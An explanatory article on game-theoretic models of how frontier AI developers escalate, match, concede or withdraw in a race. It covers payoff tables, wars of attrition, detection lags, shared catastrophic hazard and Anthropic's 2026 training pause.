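# How AI developers escalate, hold back or withdraw when rivals move

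## What a standoff between AI developers is

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers are the companies and laboratories that train advanced AI models. A few of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers because they work at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. Developers respond to one another's moves. For example, one may bring a release forward because a rival has just released a model, or have to decide whether to slow down when a rival does. A *standoff* is a situation in which each developer would gain if its rivals gave way, but all may lose if nobody does.

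A standoff differs from ordinary competition in that every developer could lose. Many people in the field, including some heads of the companies, fear that a developer in a hurry will skimp on safety work, and that this could lead to a disaster that harms every developer. Such a danger is a *shared hazard*. The opposing incentive is the *first-mover prize*, the extra gain for whoever reaches a capability first. How a developer responds to a rival depends largely on how big it thinks the hazard and the prize are.

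### Four responses to a rival's move

A developer can *escalate* by spending more money, moving faster or taking more risk than before. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, pushed the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks and described this as necessary to win the race (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025). A developer can *match* by making roughly the rival's move and no more. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for guardrails on AI on 30 November 2026, OpenAI echoed the call (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). It can *concede* by giving up a contested aim while staying in the race. Amodei used that word when he announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks (Associated Press via WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI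 model over safety concerns*, 2026). Or it can *withdraw* and stop competing at the frontier, as the start-up Inflection AI did in 2024 after Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff.

A developer can match a rival's slowdown as well as its speedup. Matching can also require little sacrifice, since a developer gives up far less by echoing a call for regulation than by delaying a model.

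Anthropic's delay fits several narrower terms. It was a *pause*, a stop that the developer can reverse, and it was *unilateral restraint*, because Anthropic had no assurance that anyone else would slow down. Amodei presented it as a step towards *pacing*, which means letting capabilities grow only as fast as safety work advances. It was not a withdrawal, since in the same essay he called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". It is harder to judge from outside whether the delay was a large concession. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But a delay is a concession only if the company could otherwise have gone ahead, and rivals have to take that on trust.

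### What developers compete over, and what they can see

Release dates are the most visible thing at stake, but they matter mainly because of the advantages that come with being first. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a first mover can usually win a larger share of the market, make it harder for customers to switch, and get computing hardware, data and research talent before they become scarce. Abraham and colleagues add influence over standards, which matters more as governments begin to write rules. A developer has more reason to fight over researchers and chips than over customers, because a lost customer may return within months, while a researcher who has joined a rival, or a year's supply of chips that a rival has bought, is gone for longer.

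The advantage of moving first may also be smaller than developers suppose. Askell and colleagues concede that a late mover can learn from the leader's research and from the market and regulations that have developed since, and they cite work which finds that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. They also point out that the race may have no endpoint. If developers are competing to stay ahead, a company that gives way today can hope to make it up later, but if they are competing to reach some final capability, one concession could be permanent.

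Developers see their rivals' released models, prices, public statements and staff departures. They can also test each other's products. OpenAI compared Anthropic's Claude models with its own on programming, writing and safety until Anthropic cut off its access in August 2025, according to *Techcrunch*, a Greek summary on Liberal.gr of reporting by TechCrunch and Wired. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for evaluation and safety work.

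Rivals mostly cannot see what happens before a release, including which model a developer is training, how capable it already is, what internal safety tests found, and how dangerous the company's leaders think it is. The *detection lag* is the time between a developer changing course and its rivals learning of it. Anthropic's delay began in November, and Amodei announced it on the last day of that month. If he had not, competitors might have noticed only when no new model appeared in the spring, and even then they could not have told a deliberate delay from a failed training run.

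### Three games in one table

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers four simple models of a standoff. Three of them fit in one table. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose once between going *fast* (training and releasing as soon as possible) and being *careful* (holding back until safety work has caught up). Neither knows the other's choice when making its own. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and only how each developer's payoffs rank determines which game it is.

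| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **A goes fast** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

As it stands, the table is a *prisoner's dilemma*. If B is careful, A gets 4 by being careful and 6 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 2 by going fast. Going fast is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) notes that this bad outcome is the game's only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which each player would do worse by changing its own move alone. The prediction is that neither developer gives way. News that a rival has slowed down doesn't help, because going fast against a careful rival brings the highest payoff in the table. Something outside the table could help, such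 as a regulator's penalty or the prospect of meeting the same rival repeatedly.

If a race between two hurried developers becomes much more dangerous, so that the payoff for both going fast falls from 2 to −4, it turns into a game of *chicken*, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other to see who swerves. Each developer now does better by being careful if its rival goes fast (0 instead of −4), but still does better by going fast if its rival is careful (6 instead of 4). One side should give way, and it will be the side that is more convinced the other won't. A does better by being careful once it puts the chance that B will go fast above one in three. Each developer therefore has a reason to look immovable, for example by spending money in advance or making promises to investors that would be embarrassing to break. If both succeed, they may both go fast and get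 −4.

If the prize for racing alone in the original table falls from 6 to 3, the game becomes an *assurance game*, also called a stag hunt after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare apiece. Both being careful is now stable, because a developer with a careful rival gets 4 by being careful and only 3 by going fast. Both going fast is also stable, because a developer that is careful alone gets 0. Which outcome they reach depends on trust. A should be careful only if it thinks the chance that B will be careful is above two in three. Confidence that the rival will slow down is therefore a reason to slow down too, whereas in chicken it is a reason to go fast.

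Changing the order of the payoffs can also remove the dilemma. If both developers got 5 each in the original table when they went fast, they would prefer racing to restraint, a game known as deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has this structure in every round: two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn 1. Restraint can be better for both only because the risk of ruin builds up over the whole race. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping ruin, which comes to less than 59 once the chance of ruin passes about 13 per cent. Abraham and colleagues likewise turn a prisoner's dilemma between countries into a coordination game by raising one number, the harm that a hurried race does to both sides. Two developers who disagree about how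 dangerous the technology is may therefore be playing different games.

Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that favour cooperation: large gains from joint care (the 4s in the table), small losses for a developer that is careful when its rival is not (the 0), small gains from exploiting a careful rival (the 6), large losses when everyone races (the 2), and high trust, meaning that each developer thinks the other is likely to be careful. Four of these work as expected, but larger losses from a general race are less reliable by themselves. They can produce a game of chicken, in which one developer gives way but each wants it to be the other.

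### Which game are they in?

Taken at face value, company leaders' statements suggest an assurance game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, a questioner asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed that he would prefer that. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and take it to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did.

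A developer's willingness to join a pause that binds everyone doesn't show whether the standoff is an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer joint care to a joint race (a payoff of 4 against 2), so they too would agree to such a pause. The games differ in whether a developer would keep to the pause once its rivals had stopped, and an answer to a hypothetical question on a stage can't reveal that. Amodei went on to say that an *enforceable* agreement was very hard to reach. In a pure assurance game, developers would need to know that the others had stopped, but nobody would need to force them to stop.

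Real situations also don't always fit a single game. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) link races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship to chicken and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. They had a language model assign games to 604 AI risks that involve several actors, and it found an average of three games that fitted each risk. They had told it to be inclusive, which inflates the count, but the ambiguity is believable. A developer could be in a stag hunt over publishing safety tests and in something close to chicken over who delays a launch.

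### The war of attrition

In each of the three games, the developers choose once and then receive their payoffs. In a *war of attrition*, each side chooses how long to stay in. Staying in reduces a side's payoff, and the last to quit wins. While the contest lasts, each side learns only that the other has not yet quit. Fudenberg and Koh trace the continuous-time version to the biologist John Maynard Smith's 1974 work.

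Suppose staying at the frontier costs each of two developers $1 billion a month more than it earns, and the survivor will collect a prize worth $12 billion. A developer breaks even on staying another month if its rival has a one-in-twelve chance of quitting during that month. If both reason this way and neither has an advantage, the contest reaches an equilibrium in which each quits with that probability every month. It lasts about six months on average, and by then the two have together spent roughly what the prize is worth. Money already spent doesn't affect the decision, so a company can continue long after an outsider would say the effort had stopped making sense.

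In a standoff, developers give way late, often with no obvious trigger. A larger prize or cheaper financing prolongs the standoff. If everyone knows which developer will run out of money first, that developer has reason to leave at once, because waiting only adds to its losses.

The same waiting can arise between developers who all want to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the hazard is high compared with the profit from further progress, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops too. If each learns of the other's stop only after a delay, each would like to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped.

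### Two meanings of "faster feedback"

People sometimes say that faster feedback will make a standoff easier or harder to resolve. They can mean two quite different things.

When rivals' moves become visible sooner, the detection lag shrinks, which generally helps restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models developers who agree to pace themselves, and finds that the agreement is harder to sustain as the lag grows, because a developer who cheats can work at full speed for longer before anyone reacts. Publishing the capabilities of models that are still in the laboratory would shorten the lag. But Fudenberg and Koh point out that with quicker news, a developer also loses less by waiting for the other side to stop first.

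The other meaning is that development speeds up, leaving less time to respond. The main reason to expect this is *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which then do the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes the early steps, from chatbots that supplied short pieces of code to agents that write entire files. WPXI reported that Anthropic had invited the research nonprofit METR to examine internal data and interview staff, and that late in 2026 METR estimated the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

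The effect of a detection lag depends on the pace of development. If one developer secretly runs at full speed while its rival holds itself to half speed, and the rival takes three months to find out, the cheat gains a lead of a month and a half of full-speed work. If AI then doubles the pace of development for both, the lead gained in three months doubles to three months of work at the old full speed. The lag would have to fall to six weeks to keep the hidden lead at its original size. A new reporting rule can therefore shorten the lag and still leave developers worse informed about how far ahead a rival is, if development speeds up by more than the lag shrinks.

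### What each kind of evidence can show

A formal model can prove that a conclusion follows from its assumptions and help identify which assumption the conclusion depends on, but the modeller chooses the payoffs. Crises between states involve real stakes and long documentary records, though governments don't have to worry about rivals hiring away their engineers. Experiments with people can establish causes, because the researcher can change one thing and hold the rest fixed, but the stakes are small and sometimes an important piece is missing. In the race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, for instance, a company that finishes behind faces no risk of disaster, so the game tests private risk and leaves out the shared hazard. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) puts language models through the same game. Such simulations are easy to repeat,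 but this one found the models' policies more extreme than people's, which is a reason not to treat them as stand-ins for executives. Market data record what firms did with real money, but mostly in industries where one firm's mistake could not ruin them all. Case histories can supply the order of events and sometimes the motive, but they cover only a few cases, chosen by someone who knew how they ended. Companies' written rules show what they are willing to promise. The pauses of 2026 are the most direct evidence, since frontier developers did slow down in view of their rivals, but there are only a few of them and much of the account comes from the companies themselves.

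## Models of why developers keep racing

Developers hold back more as a shared hazard grows in some formal models but not in others. The main difference between the models is the assumed outcome for a developer that holds back while its rivals carry on.

### Skill, safety and the number of rivals

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the first formal model of a race between AI developers in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). As restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), the model gives each team a *capability*, meaning how fast it could build a transformative AI system if it took no precautions. Each team then chooses a level of safety, and more safety makes it slower. The fastest team wins, but its system may cause a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. The model also includes *enmity*, which is how much a team minds a rival winning safely.

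In a simple version of the model, a team's speed is its capability minus its safety, and safety is the probability that its system causes no disaster. Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and each values only its own victory. If the leader's capability is 0.3 higher than the second team's, the leader can set its safety at 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If it took any more care, the second team could overtake it by taking less. If each team valued a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, the leader could raise its safety to 0.6. The second team could still overtake, but its system would have to be so much more dangerous that winning would be no better for it than losing.

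More teams make the race more dangerous because they shrink the leader's advantage. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the best team leads the second best by an average of a third when there are two teams and a sixth when there are five. For teams that value only their own victory, the average chance of disaster rises from 67 to 83 per cent. Knowing about capabilities can also increase the danger. If two such teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each does best with a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent instead of 67. Armstrong and his co-authors concluded more generally that the danger grows as teams know more about capabilities. This doesn't undermine the case for a shorter detection lag, because teams in their model learn how strong a rival is, not whether it has changed course.

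The teams in this model cannot choose to stay out of the race. Abraham and colleagues note that the model omits the incentives behind the decision to invest, which researchers have tried to include in later models.

### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

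They also find that the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm once the market exceeds a critical size, and that firms race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

Staying in a race can be rational even when the winner should expect a loss. In an invented example, five equal firms are racing and the winner's system has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Winning safely is worth 100, and every firm loses 150 in a catastrophe, so the winner's expected payoff is −25. A firm that leaves still faces the same risk and can expect −75. If it stays, it also has a one-in-five chance of winning and can expect −65. This reasoning holds only if the firm's presence adds little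 danger. If staying raised the chance of catastrophe from 50 to 56 per cent, the firm would do slightly better to leave. The excuse that the race will go on regardless is therefore more convincing from a developer in fifth place than from one whose departure would slow everyone down.

UChicago Harris suggests that the model helps explain why some AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions in development. It may, but leaders would do the same if they overstated the danger in public, or if each thought their own company would be the careful one.

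Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the industry is above or below the critical market size. With few competitors, extra resources can make the race safer, because firms can do safety work alongside capability work. In that case, a limit on chips could make the race more dangerous.

### The contest and the hazard externality

Developers have two separate reasons to go faster than they would if they decided together. First, they are competing for a prize, so a developer that finishes a month earlier improves its odds at its rivals' expense, though the industry as a whole wins nothing extra. Second, each developer bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates (the *hazard externality*).

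Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies both. The model covers a takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Safety research continues throughout, and each year of it at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64 per cent. Slower developers therefore reach each level with more safety knowledge, but they are exposed to the hazard from their existing systems for longer.

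| Three developers | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Hazard externality without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule that binds everyone | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37-month figure comes from Gan's formula for arrival dates; the other figures are Gan's own. The common rule sets the research share that is best for the three developers jointly.

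In Gan's model, developers accept another month of delay only if it removes enough danger, and racing raises the amount required. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, in which 0.01 is roughly a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, developers accept another month if it removes at least *r*, the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.0025. A racing developer accepts it only if it removes at least *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *N* is the number of developers, *κ* is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. With three developers, this threshold is about 0.083, or 33 times as high as under a common rule, and the contest term, *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, accounts for 0.075 of it.

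Gan assumes much of this. He takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chooses *κ* so that racing developers put half their computing power into research. The model's result is the increase from 18 to 69 months, which also depends on developers losing little by waiting. They earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period, so delay reduces their payoff only through the discount rate of 3 per cent a year. A company with investors to satisfy would find nearly six years much more expensive. When Gan limits the delay to 12 months, the best common rule still leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

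The contest's share of the extra risk is also uncertain. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39 per cent. The two effects multiply because a developer that counts a third of the danger is three times as willing to chase the prize. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the two figures fall to 69 and 20 per cent. Below a probability of about 12 per cent, the model can't reproduce the assumed race, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would push developers beyond it. Someone who thinks a catastrophe unlikely therefore can't use these results to argue that the prize is the main problem.

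In Gan's model, as in the two earlier ones, risk rises with the number of rivals. Two developers take 27.7 months and run a 53 per cent risk, while four take 14.6 months and run an 81 per cent risk. The result therefore holds under different assumptions about computing power, since each newcomer in Gan's model brings its own, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed total.

Developers would also slow to the pace the common rule would set if they all immediately published every capability finding. Nobody could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger its research added. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals, which the model omits.

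Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord leaves each company free to choose its speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race, but it could reduce the danger by increasing safety work. If every developer put 25 per cent of its computing power into safety instead of 5, the risk in a race would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. With the same safety effort under a common rule, the risk would be 4.1 per cent. Racing developers lose part of the benefit because they respond by raising their research share to 75 per cent, which leaves no computing power for customers. A real company could hardly stop serving its customers, so the model may overstate this response. Gan doesn't model how well the audits would work.

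### Does a larger catastrophe deter?

The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* boils the usual case for racing down to the claim that if we don't build it, they will. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, works out what follows if that is true. Two rivals are close to deploying AGI. Whoever deploys first is the leader and takes the whole prize, and the other is the follower. Let *V* be the value of AGI, *π* the probability that it is safe, *D* the cost of ruin to each rival and *I* the cost of deploying. Their expected payoffs are:

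Leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

Both lines contain the same ruin term, so it drops out of the comparison. Leading is better than following once *V* exceeds *I*/*π*, however large *D* is. But leading is worth more than nothing only once *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Tan calls the range between these two values the *suicide region*, in which each rival wants to deploy first although it expects to lose by deploying. A worse catastrophe widens this region without deterring anyone. If *π* is 0.5 and *I* is 10, the region runs from 20 to 120 when *D* is 100, and from 20 to 1,020 when *D* is 1,000.

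Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that decides against a first strike can expect to survive, because its enemy has reason to fear retaliation. Only striking risks ruin, so a more destructive war requires a larger prize to justify a strike. With the same numbers, the prize would have to be worth 120, or 1,020 in the more destructive case. An AGI developer that waits has no such safety if its rival deploys instead.

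The danger can even lead a developer to deploy sooner if it thinks its own system would be safer than a rival's. Tan calls this motive the *saviour premium* and calculates it as *D* times the difference between the two systems' probabilities of being safe. Suppose a developer gives its own system a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 45 per cent, with *D* at 100. It will then deploy once AGI is worth 10 instead of 20. Developers that worry most about catastrophe may therefore race hardest if they also distrust their rivals.

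Abraham and colleagues reach a different answer about two countries that each choose between a baseline ("careful") pace and an accelerated one. Let *A* be the payoff for getting AGI first, *B* the payoff for coming second, and *x* the chance that a careful country beats an accelerating one. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), minus *c*. With *A* at 100, *B* at 20 and *x* at 0.25, the gain before subtracting *c* is 20. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is below 20, but if it is above 20, neither has a reason to accelerate while the other stays careful.

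But joint acceleration remains an equilibrium however large *c* becomes. Once a rival is accelerating, a country bears *c* whatever it does, so *c* cancels out, as in Tan's argument, and the country still gains 20 by accelerating. In all the models, accelerating is the best response to a rival who is certain to race, but they differ on whether to treat the rival's racing as certain. Tan replies to Abraham and colleagues that they describe the choice before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way the opponent's acceleration is the default.

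That reply assumes much of what is in dispute. In Tan's own model, AGI becomes safer the longer developers work on safety, but the calculation compares leading with following at a single moment and leaves out the possibility that both developers wait. If one developer's restraint makes it more likely that nobody deploys for another year, the danger is relevant to its decision again.

Both results also assume that the second racer adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. In the example above, if the second country to accelerate added more than 20 to the expected cost, it would do better to stay careful even against a racing rival. If *c* were also above 20, restraint by both would then be the only equilibrium. Such added danger seems realistic where a developer in second place can also lose control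 of a powerful system. The present level of danger may matter as well. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two evenly matched firms pause when capabilities are only slightly ahead of safety, but race when the gap is large.

Both of Tan's remedies target payoffs that don't cancel. One is a penalty that falls only on the developer that deploys an unsafe system. It would have to equal 2*D* to produce the socially best decision. Tan concedes that nobody could put up collateral for twice the cost of global ruin, though a smaller sum would still help. The other remedy is to share the prize. The follower would need about 45 per cent of it in the example where *D* is 100. Sharing that much nearly abolishes the contest, and abolishing the contest is also the change that slows Gan's developers most if it is made first.

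### When one developer slows alone

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about unilateral restraint. According to UChicago Harris, if one company can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing, in turn, makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a developer deciding on its own how fast to move has to consider how its choice will affect its rivals' speed.

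Gan finds that rivals only partly match a developer's restraint. When one of three developers cuts its research share from 50 per cent to the common-rule level of 0.06 per cent, the other two cut theirs to 35 per cent. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is about a quarter of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve. Rivals respond less to a smaller cut. If one developer goes down to 10 per cent, the others go down only to 46 per cent.

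A small slowdown by one developer can even lead its rivals to speed up. The slowdown raises each rival's chance of winning, so each has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But with three or more developers, an extra month's lead also improves a rival's odds by more than before, which is a reason to speed up. If the race starts even, rivals slow down when the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each developer keeps whether it wins or not, where *N* is the number of developers. With two developers the threshold is zero, so any prize is enough. With three, the prize must be more than three times that amount, and with four, more than eight times. Gan's baseline is exactly at the threshold for three developers, so a very small slowdown gets almost no response.

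One developer's example should therefore influence rivals most in a two-way race, or where winning matters far more than surviving as a runner-up. A developer also has to make its restraint believable. Gan finds that a pledge by all developers to keep to the common rule wouldn't hold without enforcement, because each would gain by speeding up again. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' argument, the company's commitment must be hard to reverse, so a blog post or an internal policy probably wouldn't be enough.

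Countries that deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate without a binding promise. In a longer version of their model, Abraham and colleagues have two countries stay careful until either accelerates, after which both race permanently. This cooperation can last if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and both countries are better off in the meantime being careful than racing. The threat of a permanent race becomes a weaker deterrent as AGI comes closer, because fewer rounds remain in which to punish a country that accelerates.

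### Waiting for a rival to go first

A developer may also hold back to learn from a rival's mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each deploy an AI system now or later. A firm that deploys first gets a larger share of the market but pays for part of any harm. A firm that waits can run its own tests and watch what happens to its rival, which is informative because the two systems rest on similar technology and trouble with one suggests trouble with the other.

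When firms deploy depends on how likely the technology is to be unsafe. At a lower risk, they may deploy too early because each wants the first-mover prize. At a higher risk, they may wait too long. Both would profit if both deployed at once and learned from the result, but one or both hold back, hoping to learn from the rival's deployment instead. At a still higher risk, neither deploys early, which is also what they would choose if they decided together.

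Similar technology makes a rival's trial more informative, which encourages waiting. But it also makes it more likely that if one system is safe, the other is too, so a firm that waits risks finding a strong competitor already established. Choi and colleagues find that, on balance, similarity makes a race to deploy more likely. Some of these races come from fear of missing out, where each firm deploys because it expects the other to deploy, but would wait if it expected the other to wait.

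In this model, danger deters firms because a firm that waits avoids the liability its rival incurs, and because a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm. Both assumptions fit a faulty product better than an irreversible loss of control. The model is therefore more useful for predicting when a developer will release a chatbot or an agent than whether it will train a system it believes could ruin everyone.

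## Models of who stops first, and how quickly rivals see it

In most of the models described so far, each developer chooses its speed once. Real developers watch one another and change course, so their decisions also depend on how soon they learn of a rival's move and whether they expect it to last. Fudenberg and Koh published two models of such reactions in 2026. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart, while in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can pause and resume.

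### Stopping in full view

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. As long as either firm is advancing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and each keeps earning from the technology it has built. It is as if disaster struck when the technology crossed a hidden threshold, so only further advances could trigger it.

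If one firm has already stopped, the other should continue as long as the percentage gain in its future profits from the next step exceeds the percentage chance that the step destroys them. Another month's work that would raise all future profits by 3 per cent is worth doing if the chance of disaster is 2 per cent, but not if it is 4 per cent. In symbols, the firm stops once ∂log *π*/∂*x* ≤ *λ*(*x*), where *x* is its own technology, *π* is its profit and *λ* is the *hazard rate*, roughly the chance of disaster per unit of time.

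When both firms are still advancing, the same rule gives a point at which either would stop if its rival's technology stayed where it was, and both can calculate that point. If firm A stops there, B sees it immediately and has no reason to go on alone. A can therefore end the danger for both by stopping, and Fudenberg and Koh prove that in every equilibrium neither firm goes past this point. The proof assumes that both firms are rational, that each knows the other is, and that they agree about the hazard and the profits. Developers who disagreed about the hazard would calculate different stopping points.

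Even so, competition takes firms further than they would go if they decided together. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows steadily, and a firm's progress enlarges both its market and its share of it. If the unit of time is a year, their formulas imply that two firms able to bind each other would stop after one year, with a 22 per cent chance of disaster by then. Competing firms would stop after between 1.9 and 3.5 years, with a 44 to 78 per cent chance of disaster. They continue for longer because each is trying to gain market share, although neither gains any when both advance.

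### Why each would rather stop second

Fudenberg and Koh then add a detection lag. A firm learns of its rival's stop after a random delay, and until then it can't tell whether the rival is still going or has already stopped. During the lag, the firm that stops first loses business to its rival and remains exposed to the danger.

The table shows what each course is worth to a firm, in years of its current profit, when news takes three months on average to arrive. The values follow from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas and the numbers in their main example. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50 per cent a year, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 25 per cent. Firms discount the future at 10 per cent a year, and the hazard rate is 1, giving a 63 per cent chance of disaster in a year of racing.

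| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both stop at the same moment | 10 |
| The rival stops, and the firm stops on hearing of it | 8.9 |
| The firm stops, and the rival stops on hearing of it | 7.7 |
| Both race forever | 1.2 |
| The firm stops and the rival never does | 0.7 |

A firm gains about 1.2 years of profit by stopping second rather than first, so both may keep racing while each waits for the other to stop. But while both hold out, each loses value at a rate of about 7.5 years of profit per year, so two months of delay wipe out the gain from stopping second. Fudenberg and Koh show that when news travels fast, the expected overshoot past the stopping point is at most roughly proportional to the lag in the news.

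If news of a stop travels slowly enough, stopping first isn't worthwhile, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium. Each firm races because the other does, and neither would learn of the other's stop soon enough for it to help. In the example, this happens only if the average lag exceeds 15 years, or five years with the lowest hazard for which the example works. A lag of a few months therefore does limited harm between firms that are certain of each other's good sense.

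### A rival that might never stop

The result changes if each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh call this type "crazy", but a rival whose leaders thought the technology harmless would behave the same way. In this model, *trust* is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

Suppose two firms could both stop today without waiting for proof that the other has done so. If its rival never stops, a firm that stops ends up 0.44 years of profit worse off than if it had raced on. If its rival is rational, a firm that waits for proof loses about 4.5 years of profit when the average lag is two years. A firm should therefore stop without proof if the odds that its rival is rational are better than 0.44 to 4.5, a probability of about 9 per cent. At the same lag, stopping first and relying on the rival to follow when it hears requires a higher probability,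 about 17 per cent.

These two levels divide trust into three zones:

- **Low trust (below 9 per cent):** every equilibrium ends in disaster, because neither firm ever stops.
- **Medium trust (9 to 17 per cent):** rational firms may stop together at once, but racing forever is an equilibrium too.
- **High trust (above 17 per cent):** stopping first can pay, which limits how likely two rational firms are to race forever. At 50 per cent trust, that probability is at most about 4 per cent.

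Faster news moves the two levels in opposite directions.

| Average lag | Trust needed to stop together without proof | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 9% | 17% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 6 months | 18% | 8% |

Better monitoring can rule out an early stop before further improvement makes one possible again. If trust is 10 per cent, the firms can stop together when the lag is two years, but not when it is one year. The wait for proof is then short enough that each firm prefers to wait, but neither will go first because it would still be alone for too long. At six months, going first is worthwhile and the firms can stop together again. Even then, with trust so low, the probability that two rational firms race forever could be as high as 59 per cent.

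This reversal needs fairly special conditions. In the example, it occurs only when trust is between about 7 and 12 per cent. With a hazard rate of 0.6 instead of 1, the same formulas give a range of about 34 to 42 per cent, because firms need more trust to stop developing a less dangerous technology. Above these ranges, faster news doesn't prevent an early stop. There is therefore still a case for monitoring, but a modest improvement in monitoring between rivals that distrust each other may achieve nothing or make matters worse.

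Existing systems might still cause a disaster after a firm stops development. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firm's choice then depends on how fast the hazard is growing relative to its present level. Suppose the discount rate is 10 per cent, and the next step would raise profits by 7 per cent but permanently add 2 percentage points to the yearly hazard. If the hazard is already 10 per cent, the extra danger reduces the value of the firm's future profits by about 0.02/(0.10 + 0.10), or 10 per cent, so the firm should stop. If the hazard is already 30 per cent, the reduction is only about 5 per cent and the firm should continue, because a developer that thinks disaster is likely anyway has less to lose by racing.

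### Pacing, and why racing can persist

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can choose any speed from zero to full speed and change it at any time. The model has a *safety threshold*, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, which rises at a steady speed *g*. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. When the leading firm is above it, both firms face the hazard, and pausing removes the hazard only once the threshold catches up. The firms are pacing when both are level with the threshold and advance at speed *g*.

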